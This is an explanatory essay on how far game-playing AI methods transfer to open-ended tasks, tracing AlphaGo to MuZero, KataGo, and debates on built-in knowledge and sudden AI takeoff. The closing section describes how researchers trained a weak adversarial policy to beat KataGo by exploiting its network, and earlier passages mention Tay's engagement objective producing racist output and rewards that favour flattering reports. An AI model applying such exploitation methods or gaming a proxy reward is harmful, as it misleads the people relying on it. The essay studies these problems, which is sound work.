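# From Games to Open-Ended Tasks: What Game-Playing AI Transfers and What People Still Design

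## Games, open-ended tasks and the meaning of transfer

Game-playing AI builds programs that play board games, card games and video games. The field is almost as old as the computer. Alan Turing and David Champernowne began designing a chess program in 1948, before any machine could run it, and Turing later played a game by following the instructions on paper, taking about half an hour per move. Decades later, programs caught up with the best human players in backgammon in 1992 and in chess in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. They did the same in Go in March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) recounts that experts had thought even grandmaster-level Go was at least ten years away.

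The companies that pay for game-playing programs also hope the same techniques will work on tasks that have no fixed rules, no perfect simulator and no exact score. Whether they have depends on what counts as transfer and on how much of the work people did before the machine began to learn.

### Learning tic-tac-toe by trial and error

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to show all the parts of reinforcement learning. Two players take turns marking squares on a three-by-three board, and the first to get three in a row wins. Suppose a program starts with only the legal moves. Reinforcement learning trains the program by trial and error, so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. The reward is a number that training pushes the program to increase. Here it is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The environment is whatever the program acts in during training, including the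 rules for what each move does and how it scores. The policy is the part of the program that picks a move in a given position, or gives each possible move a probability.

One simple method keeps a table with an entry for every position, which estimates the reward the game will end in. Finished games have their true scores and all other entries start at 0. On its turn the program looks up the positions its possible moves would lead to and usually takes the highest. Now and then it moves at random, since otherwise it would never discover a good move that the table underrates. As the game goes on, it shifts the entry for each earlier position a little towards the entry for the later one:

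V(earlier) ← V(earlier) + α · [V(later) − V(earlier)]

V is the table entry and α is a small fraction, say 0.1, that sets how fast the program learns. If the program wins by chance, the final position is worth 1, so the entry just before it goes from 0 to 0.1. The next time the same moves come up, that entry rises to 0.19, and the one before it goes from 0 to 0.01. Over thousands of games, the effect of the result spreads back from the last move to the opening, and the policy improves even though nobody has shown the program a good move.

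The program also needs an opponent, which in self-play is a copy or an earlier version of itself. Because this opponent is always about as strong as the program, even a small improvement changes the results at once, an advantage that Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) describes. Self-play thereby produces a curriculum, the choice and order of tasks or opponents that a system meets in training. People can also plan a curriculum by hand, starting the program on boards one move from the end and working back to the empty board. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this kind of design as a sequence of tasks that ends with the real one.

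A table can hold the value of every position in tic-tac-toe, where nine squares with three possible contents allow at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, too many for a table, so Go programs use a neural network instead. The network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, and it estimates the value of a new position from similar positions it was trained on.

### Go and the market report

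Although Go is hard for people, it is unusually convenient for a machine. Plaat classes it as a game of perfect information with alternating turns and discrete moves, about 250 of them in a typical position. The game involves no chance, and a short program can hold the rules and compute exactly what follows from any move. Such a program is a simulator, and Stein (2018), in *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World*, points out that AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero cannot plan without one. A game ends with a winner after a few hundred moves at most. Records of human play were also available, and AlphaGo drew millions of positions from tens of thousands of these games.

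Here, an open-ended task is one with no complete list of actions, no perfect simulator and no exact formula for success. (Researchers also use "open-ended" in a different sense, for systems that keep producing new tasks.) For example, a maker of electric bicycles might ask a consultant for a report on whether to start selling in Portugal.

| What Go has | What the market report has |
|---|---|
| The same move always has the same effect | The same email to an importer may bring a price list or silence |
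| Both players see everything | Rivals' costs and plans are hidden, and so is some of what the client wants |
| A list of legal moves | Any search, phone call, chart or sentence |
| A perfect simulator | No program that computes how buyers, rivals or the client will react |
| Short games | Weeks of work, then perhaps years before anyone knows if the advice was good |
| A win or a loss | The client's opinion, which may change |
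| Many recorded human games | Many old reports, often private, few with a note of whether they proved right |

Every row fails outright except the last, which fails in part. But the rows don't matter equally, as games themselves show. Chance and hidden information make a game harder, but programs can still play it well. A program mastered backgammon, which uses dice, in 1992. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of training environments, counts information as perfect only if what the system observes at each step matches the true state of the environment. Poker fails that test because it hides the opponents' cards. Yet in January 2017 the program Libratus finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals after twenty days of play.

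Backgammon and poker still had a simulator and a score. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student in robotics at Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine in 2018 that all the celebrated results came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". In her own field, a robot arm could learn the basics from simulated physics, but the simulation missed the details of touch that matter for screwing on a bottle cap.

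A language model writes by choosing from a fixed stock of text fragments, so formally it has a list of legal moves, as discrete as those in Go. But the report's success depends on decisions about whom to call and what to leave out, and nobody can list those in advance.

The remaining question is how to score the reports. The client's rating of each report could serve as the reward, but a confident, flattering report might well get a higher rating than a correct one. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in March 2016, is a notorious example of a stand-in goal producing bad behavior. Tay's objective was to engage people, and according to the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, racist insults turned out to be the best way to do it. Microsoft took Tay offline in less than a day.

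Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* treats the ability to check solutions as equivalent to the ability to create a reinforcement-learning environment. A maths problem can be checked with an answer key, and a programming problem with enough test cases. A reward computed by an automatic check is usually called a verifiable reward. Parts of the market report could have one. A program can check whether the sums add up or whether the import duty matches the official figure, but not whether Portugal is a good choice.

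According to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (quoted in Willison, 2025), an AI system can "practice" a task if the task can be reset, the system can make many attempts efficiently, and an automatic process can reward each attempt. Writing a report can meet the first two conditions if the system works from a frozen folder of documents instead of the live world, because it can then start over as often as needed. The third condition is harder to meet. The frozen folder also changes the task, since a consultant writing a report can normally phone people for information.

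### Two things that can transfer

The tic-tac-toe program's table is useless for Connect Four, because every entry describes a three-by-three board. In *Pgx* (2023), a collection of game simulators, tic-tac-toe gives the learner a 3×3×2 block of numbers and accepts nine actions, while Connect Four gives a 6×7×2 block and accepts seven. But the update rule contains nothing specific to either board, so the program can still use it to learn Connect Four, given a Connect Four environment, a neural network in place of the table and a new round of training.

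Method transfer means that the same learning algorithm works on a new problem after people have set it up and trained it again. AlphaZero mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi this way. Trained-model transfer, by contrast, means that a model trained on one task does better on a different task, with little or no further training.

The two claims need different evidence. Evidence for trained-model transfer has to come from a comparison. Researchers train one copy of a model on the game, give a second copy the same amount of training on something else, and test both on a task that neither has practised. The difference between their scores is what matters, because a good score alone may reflect what the model could do beforehand. In 2018 Quanta Magazine reported that IMPALA, a DeepMind system that learned 57 Atari games and 30 three-dimensional levels, seemed to improve at some games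 by playing others. To establish that, researchers would want to compare it with systems that had each practised a single game for just as long.

For method transfer, the retrained system's score also matters, preferably compared with that of the best existing approach to the new problem. But one also has to know what people changed, and Stein is unusually candid about this in describing his work on robot navigation. He and his colleagues wanted a robot to reach a point about 100 metres away in a building it had never seen. They carried over a tree search similar to AlphaZero's, which tries out sequences of moves in advance, but had to define the moves themselves because a building has no rules that specify them. They treated each boundary between mapped and unmapped space as one action that would either lead to the goal or not, and used machine learning to estimate the probability of each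 outcome. In simulation, the robot stopped entering offices by mistake and reached the goal much sooner. Stein adds that the same model would be useless for cleaning the dishes.

Some successes produce neither kind of transfer. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) wrote that Deep Blue's makers had learned how to build a chess program, but that neither this knowledge nor the program was useful beyond similar board games.

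### Skill that money can buy

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, had a general explanation for this. A high score on a task known in advance is weak evidence of the ability to handle new tasks, because developers can raise the score without improving that ability, in either of two ways.

Built-in knowledge can make a program skilled at a game without any ability to generalise. A tic-tac-toe program that runs through every possible continuation never loses, but Chollet puts it at the bottom of his scale of generalisation because no situation it meets can be new to it or its author. Unlimited practice can also produce skill of this kind. A huge lookup table could store situations with a good action for each, and respond to a new situation by copying the action for the most similar one. If filled densely enough, the table would master any video game that can generate endless training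 data, but more data would improve it only at that game.

We can infer broader ability from a person's skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that are also useful elsewhere. A program can find the same moves by a shortcut that doesn't require those abilities. Chollet's scale has three levels above its zero point. Local generalisation handles new examples of a known task, such as telling cats from dogs in unfamiliar photographs. Broad generalisation handles a whole class of tasks, including situations the designers did not foresee, such as a robot making coffee in a strange kitchen. Extreme generalisation handles entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met before. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills.

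Chollet grants that skill gained through unlimited practice is adequate when the task is all one wants. Someone who only needs a machine to play chess has no reason to care how it generalises. This helps little with the market report, since unlimited practice requires a simulator to practise in and a score to improve.

It has proved difficult to measure this ability separately from skill gained through heavy training. Chollet tried to do so with ARC, a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule and the solver applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), on which Chollet worked, acknowledges that developers have probably trained models heavily for the first two versions, intentionally or not. A model can generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on its own solutions, millions of times over. The paper's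 evidence is a single striking observation. While reasoning about a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's numbering of colours, which the prompt had not mentioned.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a separate concern that a test based so closely on one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence. Unfamiliar tasks have also not kept scores low for long. Leading models scored below 1% in March 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with a special test setup.

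### What people put in

Chollet makes one more distinction that bears on method transfer. A situation can be new to the system, or new to the system and its developer both. Only the second standard takes account of what the developer built in, and for a learning system that can be a great deal. It falls under seven headings, which even tic-tac-toe can illustrate:

1. Goal and reward: +1 for three in a row, −1 if the opponent gets there first.
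2. Environment: a program that enforces the rules and supplies an opponent.
3. Curriculum: nearly finished boards first, whole games later.
4. Input and action format: the 3×3×2 block of numbers and the nine permitted actions.
5. Learning algorithm: the update rule, with α set to 0.1.
6. Human data: records of games between people, for the program to imitate before it practises.
7. Checking of results: a person who plays against the finished program and looks for blunders.

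All this takes an afternoon for tic-tac-toe, but Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) argue in *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL* that it is most of the job in robotics. Their experiment shows how much the results depend on it. They took simulated robots whose training environments engineers had already tuned, undid one human choice at a time, retrained the robots, and scored every result in an untuned environment.

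A robot hand scored 38,777 with all the engineers' choices in place. It scored 0 without reward shaping, the intermediate rewards that people add to guide learning before the final result is known. It scored 2,114 with unprocessed observations and 21,530 with raw motor commands. For a humanoid robot, removing the shaped reward lowered the score only from 7,554 to 5,237, but raw motor commands lowered it to 67 and unprocessed observations to 0. One of the engineers' choices reduced the hand's score, which rose to 141,155 when the hand trained on a single goal instead of the variety they had provided.

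The inputs that matter differ from one robot to the next, and engineers find them by trial and error. Park and colleagues observe that practitioners often run a standard learning algorithm at its default settings and spend their effort on the environment. A report that "the same algorithm" solved a new problem can therefore be true and still leave out most of the work. Park and colleagues complain that published work tends to describe the finished environment without a procedure for producing one for another robot or task. They want benchmarks to include the untuned version of each environment too, so that the work of tuning counts towards the result.

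## AlphaGo to MuZero: removing human knowledge from board-game programs

Between 2015 and 2019 DeepMind built four board-game programs, each needing less human knowledge than the one before. They are probably the best-known example of a learning method carrying over to new problems. DeepMind's researchers were also unusually open about what they still supplied by hand.

| What people supplied | AlphaGo (2015–16) | AlphaGo Zero (2017) | AlphaZero (2017) | MuZero (2019) |
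|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert games to imitate | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hand-made features of the position | Yes | No | No | No |
| Symmetries of the Go board | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rules for planning ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rules for running and scoring training games | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Format for positions and moves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tree search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

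### AlphaGo: expert games and tree search

A typical Go position has about 250 available moves, so looking just three turns ahead means considering more than 15 million sequences. Chess programs had long used minimax, which tries every move as far ahead as time allows and assumes that both players choose their best option. Monte Carlo tree search, which appeared in 2006, deliberately skips some moves. It repeatedly explores promising sequences and averages how good they turn out to be. Plaat, who had learned minimax like other researchers of that generation, recalls the new method as an upset, but it worked much better in Go. Programs that used it reached a strong amateur level, with much help from hand-made rules for choosing moves and judging positions.

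AlphaGo combined this search with two neural networks. The policy network gave each move a probability, so the search could concentrate on a few plausible ones. The value network estimated who would win from a position, so the search didn't have to continue to the end of the game. DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes how the program first learned from thousands of expert games and then improved by playing against versions of itself. The value network learned to predict the winners of self-play games. AlphaGo also used rollouts, in which a simpler policy quickly played the game to the end from the position under study. The networks received the positions of the stones and a small number of features that people had designed for Go.

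The first version of AlphaGo ran on 176 graphics processors and beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. The version that beat Lee Sedol five months later had larger networks and ran on 48 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks.

### AlphaGo Zero: starting from random play

AlphaGo Zero began with random network weights and no human games. Its input was the positions of the black and white stones on the current board and over the last few moves. It used one network instead of two, and no rollouts. According to *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, after 36 hours of training it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0, using four TPUs to its opponent's 48.

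DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and matched it against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Master used the same kind of network, search and learning algorithm, but it first trained on human expert games and used the old hand-made features. AlphaGo Zero won 89–11. The match was close to a clean test of how much the human games and features helped, but Master also differed in using rollouts.

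In another comparison, Silver and colleagues took a network identical to the self-taught program's and trained it to predict expert moves. This network played better at first, but the self-taught program beat it within the first 24 hours of training, even though the expert-trained network remained better at predicting professionals' moves.

Discarding human games accounts for only part of the improvement. The researchers also trained several network designs on the same set of self-play games, and two changes made by people raised playing strength. Switching to a newer design added over 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Merging the policy and value networks added roughly another 600.

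The paper lists the Go knowledge that remained, and presents it as what someone would have to replace before the program could learn another game of the same type:

1. The exact rules, which the search uses to work out future positions and score finished games.
2. A version of the scoring rules suited to computers, because the usual human ones are not well defined when a game stops before the borders are settled.
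3. Input in the form of a 19×19 image, with a network built to match the grid.
4. The symmetries of Go. A position means the same after a rotation or reflection, so each one yields eight training examples.

People also had to choose the search settings. They used an automatic tuning procedure to look for the ones that made AlphaGo Zero play best with an already trained network.

### The loop of search and learning

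AlphaZero, announced in December 2017, generalised the algorithm to chess and shogi. Its core is a loop in which the search improves on the network's move choices, and the network is then trained to match the search's results.

For any position s, the network produces two things: a list p of probabilities for the possible moves, and a value v between −1 and +1 that estimates the result for the player to move. The program then runs 800 simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and works down the tree of moves explored so far, at every step taking the move with the highest sum

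Q(s, a) + k · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached after playing move a. P(s, a) is the network's probability for the move, N(s, a) is the number of times simulations have tried it, N(s) is the total for all moves, and k sets how much the program explores. The second term is a bonus for moves that have a high probability but that simulations have rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program adds it to the tree and updates the averages for the moves that led to it.

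Suppose there are three legal moves, with network probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and k is 1. If all three led to equally good positions, 100 simulations would split about 50, 30 and 20. If the first move instead has an average value of 0.30, against 0.23 and 0.19 for the others, the search keeps returning to it until its shrinking bonus offsets its higher average value. That happens at roughly 70, 20 and 10 visits, where the sums of value and bonus are 0.370, 0.373 and 0.372.

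The shares of visits, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, form a new list of probabilities called π. The program picks its move from π, makes the move, and searches again for the other side. At the end of the game the rules give the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, seen from the side whose turn it was. Every position in the game is now a training example, and the program adjusts the network to reduce the loss

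l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities p match the search's π. The third, scaled by a small constant c, keeps the network's adjustable numbers, θ, from growing large, which helps to stop the network from memorising its examples.

For the position above, suppose the network had estimated v = 0.2 and the player to move went on to win, so z = 1. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. With natural logarithms, the second is

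−(0.7 · log 0.5 + 0.2 · log 0.3 + 0.1 · log 0.2) = 0.485 + 0.241 + 0.161 = 0.887

The loss before the last term is therefore 0.64 + 0.887 = 1.527. Even if p matched π exactly, the second term would still be 0.802, so correcting the move probabilities could reduce the loss by only 0.085. The best value for v may also be below 1. If players win 60% of the games from positions like this one and lose the rest, the best estimate is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is what the network gave.

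The adjusted network makes the next search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better moves to imitate. Nobody has to say what a good move is. The only outside information comes from the rules, which decide the result of each game.

The search makes the program much stronger. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo Zero's final network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 when it searched first. Without search, it was slightly weaker than the original AlphaGo.

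### One algorithm, a separate network for each game

In chess, pawns only move forward and castling differs between the two sides, so AlphaZero could no longer rely on symmetry. It also had to allow for draws. DeepMind dropped a step in which each new network had to beat the previous best before taking over, and reused almost all the settings across the three games. The knowledge that remained makes a list of five items in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), by Silver, Hubert and colleagues:

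1. Positions and moves take the form of stacked grids that match the board.
2. The program has perfect knowledge of the rules, and the search uses them to compute positions, recognise the end of a game and score it.
3. The rules also shape the grids. Chess needs some for castling and for pawns that turn into other pieces, and shogi needs some for captured pieces that return to the board.
4. The typical number of legal moves sets how much random noise the program adds in order to explore.
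5. Games that run too long stop, and count as draws in chess and shogi. In Go, the program scores the board as it stands.

Designing AlphaZero's move encoding took some care. It represents a chess move as one of 4,672 possibilities, arranged by starting square, direction and distance, with extra grids for knight moves and promotions. Shogi has 11,259 possibilities. The exact arrangement mattered little. When the researchers tried a plain list of moves instead, training was slightly slower and the final result was almost identical.

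*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reported the final results a year later. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion. In Go it won 61% against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for the same number of steps, even though that version had used symmetry to get eight times as much data. AlphaZero examined only about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish, so its network was evidently directing the search to promising positions.

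Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. Those times were short only because 5,000 TPUs generated the games while another 16 trained the network.

DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, starting from random weights every time. The chess network could not take a shogi position as input, because the two games need inputs of different sizes. Only the training method transferred between games. The evidence for that transfer is strong, because the list of changes between games is short and public, and the retrained program beat champion programs in chess and shogi. The Go result is weaker evidence, because AlphaZero played a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for less than a quarter as many steps as the strongest version. The evidence also covers only games with two players, open information, no chance and exact rules. The researchers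 did not test whether a network trained on chess would learn shogi faster than an untrained one.

### MuZero: planning without the rules

In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would help with "other structured problems" such as protein folding, saving energy and finding new materials. AlphaZero, however, needs a simulator to plan. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the rules used in the search with a model that the program learns.

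MuZero has three learned parts. The first turns the current board or screen into a hidden state, a block of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third takes a hidden state and produces move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board. The search can therefore run on hidden states, without computing real future positions.

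To train these parts, the program picks a position from a game it has played and feeds in the five moves that followed. At each step, it compares its predictions with the search's recommendation at that point, the game's outcome and the reward received. The hidden state only has to carry information that helps with those three predictions, and it need not resemble a board.

AlphaZero's search had used the rules in three places, and MuZero does without them in each:

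- To find the next position, it uses the learned prediction.
- To exclude illegal moves deeper in the tree, it relies on the network, which quickly learns not to suggest moves that never occur in its training games.
- To recognise the end of a game, it does nothing special. The search may run on past the end, and training teaches the network to go on predicting the same result.

The MuZero paper's abstract describes the program as playing "without any knowledge of the game rules", which is true of its planning but not of the whole set-up. An ordinary chess program still enforces the rules in every training game, supplies the legal moves in the current position and reports the winner. People also designed the input format. For chess, they used their knowledge of the rules to extend the input from the last 8 positions to the last 100 so that the network could predict draws correctly.

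MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and did slightly better in Go, with less computation for each position. It was trained with searches lasting about a tenth of a second, but with its learned model it could search for up to ten seconds and still play as well as a program that used the true rules.

The same algorithm then learned 57 Atari video games from the screen. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, its median score was 2,041%, against 1,921% for the previous best system, which it beat in 42 of the games. It did badly in a few, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it scored 0 and the human tester 4,753. A player of that game has to get through a long series of correct actions before earning any points, and a program that learns from reward has little to learn from if it never earns any.

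Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the method could open the way to real-world problems that have no perfect simulator, but the amount of practice it needs is an obstacle. MuZero's main results took 20 billion frames for each Atari game, which is more than ten years of play at 60 frames a second. A version designed to use less data reached a median score of 731% with 200 million frames, or about five and a half weeks of play. It's easy to get ten years of practice from a video game, because the game is itself a simulator and many copies can run at once. Someone advising a bicycle maker on Portugal cannot launch the product thousands of times to learn how buyers react. MuZero can plan without a simulator, but it still needs one for training, or something else it can practise on as easily.

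MuZero's learned model predicts a single outcome for each action, so the researchers left random outcomes to future work. The method also does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker. These two further limits matter for open-ended tasks. In the 2019 work, the researchers again trained MuZero separately for each game, and they used different settings for Atari, including 50 simulations per move instead of the 800 used for board games. DeepMind later applied MuZero outside games, to video compression.

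### What hand-chosen Go knowledge is worth

DeepMind had shown that a Go program can do without human features. David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street asked how much less computation a program would need to learn if some of them were put back. His program KataGo, the target of the attacks in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), also learns only from self-play and starts from random moves. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) compares it with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reconstruction of AlphaZero, which had needed about 74 years of graphics-processor time. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo with about 1.4 years, roughly a fiftieth as much, using fewer than 30 processors over 19 days.

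Most of the saving came from techniques that do not use knowledge of Go. Wu repeated the first two days of training with one technique removed each time and estimated how much longer the program took to reach the same strength without it.

| Technique removed | Specific to Go? | Training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing a few long searches with many short ones | No | 1.37 times |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then leaving the bad ones out of the training data | No | 1.25 times |
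| Giving the network a summary of the whole board | No | 1.60 times |
| Also predicting the opponent's reply | No | 1.30 times |
| Also predicting the final score and who will own each point | Yes | 1.65 times |
| Hand-chosen input features and two small shortcuts | Yes | 1.55 times |

Multiplying the savings from each technique gives a factor of about 2.6 for the Go-specific techniques, about 3.6 for the general ones, and 9.1 for all of them. Wu thinks this understates the total, since some techniques were still becoming more useful when the two-day runs ended, and he attributes part of the remaining difference to engineering.

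One of the hand-chosen features marks stones that a player can capture in a "ladder", a forced chase that may run across the whole board. Human beginners learn about ladders almost at once, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training. With this feature, the network does not have to discover the pattern itself.

The ownership target works differently. A game of Go yields one bit of information, win or loss, after a few hundred moves. If a player lost because of a misjudged corner, the result doesn't identify that corner as the cause. Training the network to predict the owner of every point shows it where it went wrong. Wu suspects that this approach will help whenever a result is made up of smaller results that a program can also observe. If so, what carries over from Go is advice for designers, who still have to find the right smaller results for each new problem.

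### Marcus and Sutton on built-in knowledge

The title *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* annoyed Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, treats a system's abilities as the product of four things: built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. He argues as follows:

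1. A true blank slate would have a minimal learning rule and nothing else built in.
2. DeepMind's programmers built in Monte Carlo tree search, the rules and the structure of the board. They also built in convolution, a network design that recognises the same pattern wherever it appears on the board. The programs learned none of this.
3. DeepMind's earlier Atari player had much less built in, with no rules and no tree search, and it presumably could not have mastered Go.
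4. So the Go programs owe their success partly to what people built in. They illustrate "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".
5. Other tasks will need other built-in parts, such as operations on sentence structure for language, geometry for vision, and an understanding of other minds for forming alliances.

The second step is plainly right, and DeepMind concedes most of it in its lists. The third is a guess, because Marcus had no evidence for his suspicion that DeepMind had tried its Atari system on Go and not reported the failure.

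Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. In *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), he argues that researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. But the price of computation keeps falling. Within slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that depend on human knowledge. He concludes that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His example from chess is Kasparov's defeat in 1997 by a program that relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game.

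Marcus and Sutton could agree on every fact about AlphaZero and still disagree, because Marcus counts tree search as built-in machinery, while Sutton counts it as a general method for turning computation into better decisions. Nielsen, in notes on Sutton's essay, names search and learning as the two methods Sutton mainly has in mind. The underlying factual question is whether the same few methods keep working as tasks change, or whether every new kind of task needs its own built-in parts.

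MuZero gives some support to each of them. It could plan without being given the rules, which were on Marcus's list. Marcus had also written that tree search was of little value in Atari games, and that one system for both Atari and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than a system for either alone. MuZero used the same search method for both. When its developers replaced the search-based training with the kind usually used in Atari systems, *Ms. Pac-Man* scores ended up much lower. That makes tree search look like a general method, which fits Sutton's view. But people built tree search and convolution into MuZero, and nobody has shown a program reaching this level in Go by learning to search on its own from scratch.

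KataGo's results suggest that human knowledge reduces the computation needed by a factor of roughly 2.6. If the cost of computation halves every two years, waiting less than three years would give the same saving, which fits Sutton's claim about the long run. But a factor of 2.6 is well worth having for anyone with a fixed budget today, and Wu remarks that AlphaZero's success without features based on such knowledge is far from making them obsolete.

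Later large language models are a harder test for Marcus's fifth step, because he expected language to need its own built-in machinery. These models have no built-in grammar and learn by predicting the next fragment of text, yet a single trained model can write essays and computer programs in many styles and languages. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, DeLong (2025) argues that such models have made the bitter lesson "much truer than Sutton would have dared imagine", at least where data is plentiful or there is a world to explore by simulation, and asks where the limits are.

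Marcus's prediction about grammar has held up poorly. The second step of his argument still holds, because people still choose the network's design, the training objective and the form of the input. Language models also learn from an immense quantity of human writing. AlphaGo Zero had eliminated human data, but language models use far more of it than earlier Go programs did. In Marcus's scheme, this writing counts as experience rather than something built in, but people still supplied it.

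### Yudkowsky and Hanson on simple architectures

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the economist Robin Hanson had argued for years about whether a single AI system could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, an event they call "foom". Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took the new program as evidence for his side. His reasoning runs roughly like this:

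1. On Hanson's view, as Yudkowsky understands it, ability in any field depends mainly on accumulated knowledge and on many specialised components from many companies. A system's architecture, its basic design, matters less.
2. If so, a program that discards the accumulated knowledge of a field should get worse, and one laboratory should not be able to get far ahead of everyone else.
3. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of Go theory, became simpler and became stronger. In about two years, Go programs went from no match for a professional to far beyond any human.
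4. So a better architecture can produce very fast gains, and accumulated human knowledge offers little protection against them.

Yudkowsky called this "an element of evidence", not a proof. He granted that AlphaGo is not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise alone. He also anticipated the objection that the wider world may be full of hard-won facts that people have gathered over centuries and that an AI could not absorb quickly.

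Hanson replied that computer science already has many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a straight line to data. All of them together had not come close to human-level AI. In practice, people solve most problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and the main difficulty is managing the complexity. AlphaGo Zero is a valuable new tool of the same kind, but Hanson had never claimed that there were none left to find, so finding another is weak evidence about whether a broad system can be simple. The complexity of the strongest broad systems, once they exist, would be better evidence.

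Given what was known in 2017, Hanson's reply seems stronger. The fact that programs don't need human knowledge to play Go well is weak evidence that they can do without it elsewhere. Good play in Go follows entirely from the rules, so a program with enough computation can work out what people took centuries to find. But what a Lisbon shop will pay for an electric bicycle doesn't follow from any rules a program could be given.

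Yudkowsky's point about a single laboratory also soon became outdated. He attributed DeepMind's lead to its access to TPUs, its expertise in using existing ideas, or both. By early 2019 Facebook had reproduced the result on ordinary graphics processors, and Wu had done so with a fiftieth of Facebook's computation. A simple architecture lets one group move fast, but it also makes the group's results easy for others to reproduce.

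Language models are the kind of broad system that Hanson said would be informative, and they support each side in part. Each model is built around one network of many similar layers, trained with one main objective and useful for an enormous range of tasks. This is much closer to Yudkowsky's picture than to a patchwork of specialised modules, although companies add further training, tools and checks. The models also absorb centuries of recorded human knowledge within months, which Yudkowsky said Hanson's side would have to assume an AI could not do. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, however, they need that knowledge, and no laboratory has produced a comparable model from scratch. Several companies also have models of similar strength, whereas Yudkowsky's argument would suggest that one should be far ahead.

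## Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

By 2022 David Wu's KataGo was the strongest Go program that anyone could download, and many professionals were studying with it. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues then trained a much smaller network that plays Go about as well as a beginner but beat KataGo in almost every game. Their paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, bears on whether skill transfers within a single game, from the positions a program usually encounters to unusual ones.

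### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

During a game, the attacker in these experiments can only place stones or pass, like any player. Its one advantage is that it can run KataGo's network on any position and see which moves the network rates highest. It cannot read the network's internal numbers. KataGo stays fixed while the attacker learns.

Wang and colleagues looked for an attacker that beats KataGo but loses to human players KataGo can beat, because a program that won by playing better Go would reveal little about KataGo's weaknesses.

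The researchers trained the attacker with a loop much like AlphaZero's, but its opponent was a frozen KataGo instead of a copy of itself. When the attacker searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because the attacker started from random play, the researchers gave it a curriculum that began with early, weak versions of KataGo that did no search, moved on to later versions, and ended with the strongest version using more and more search.

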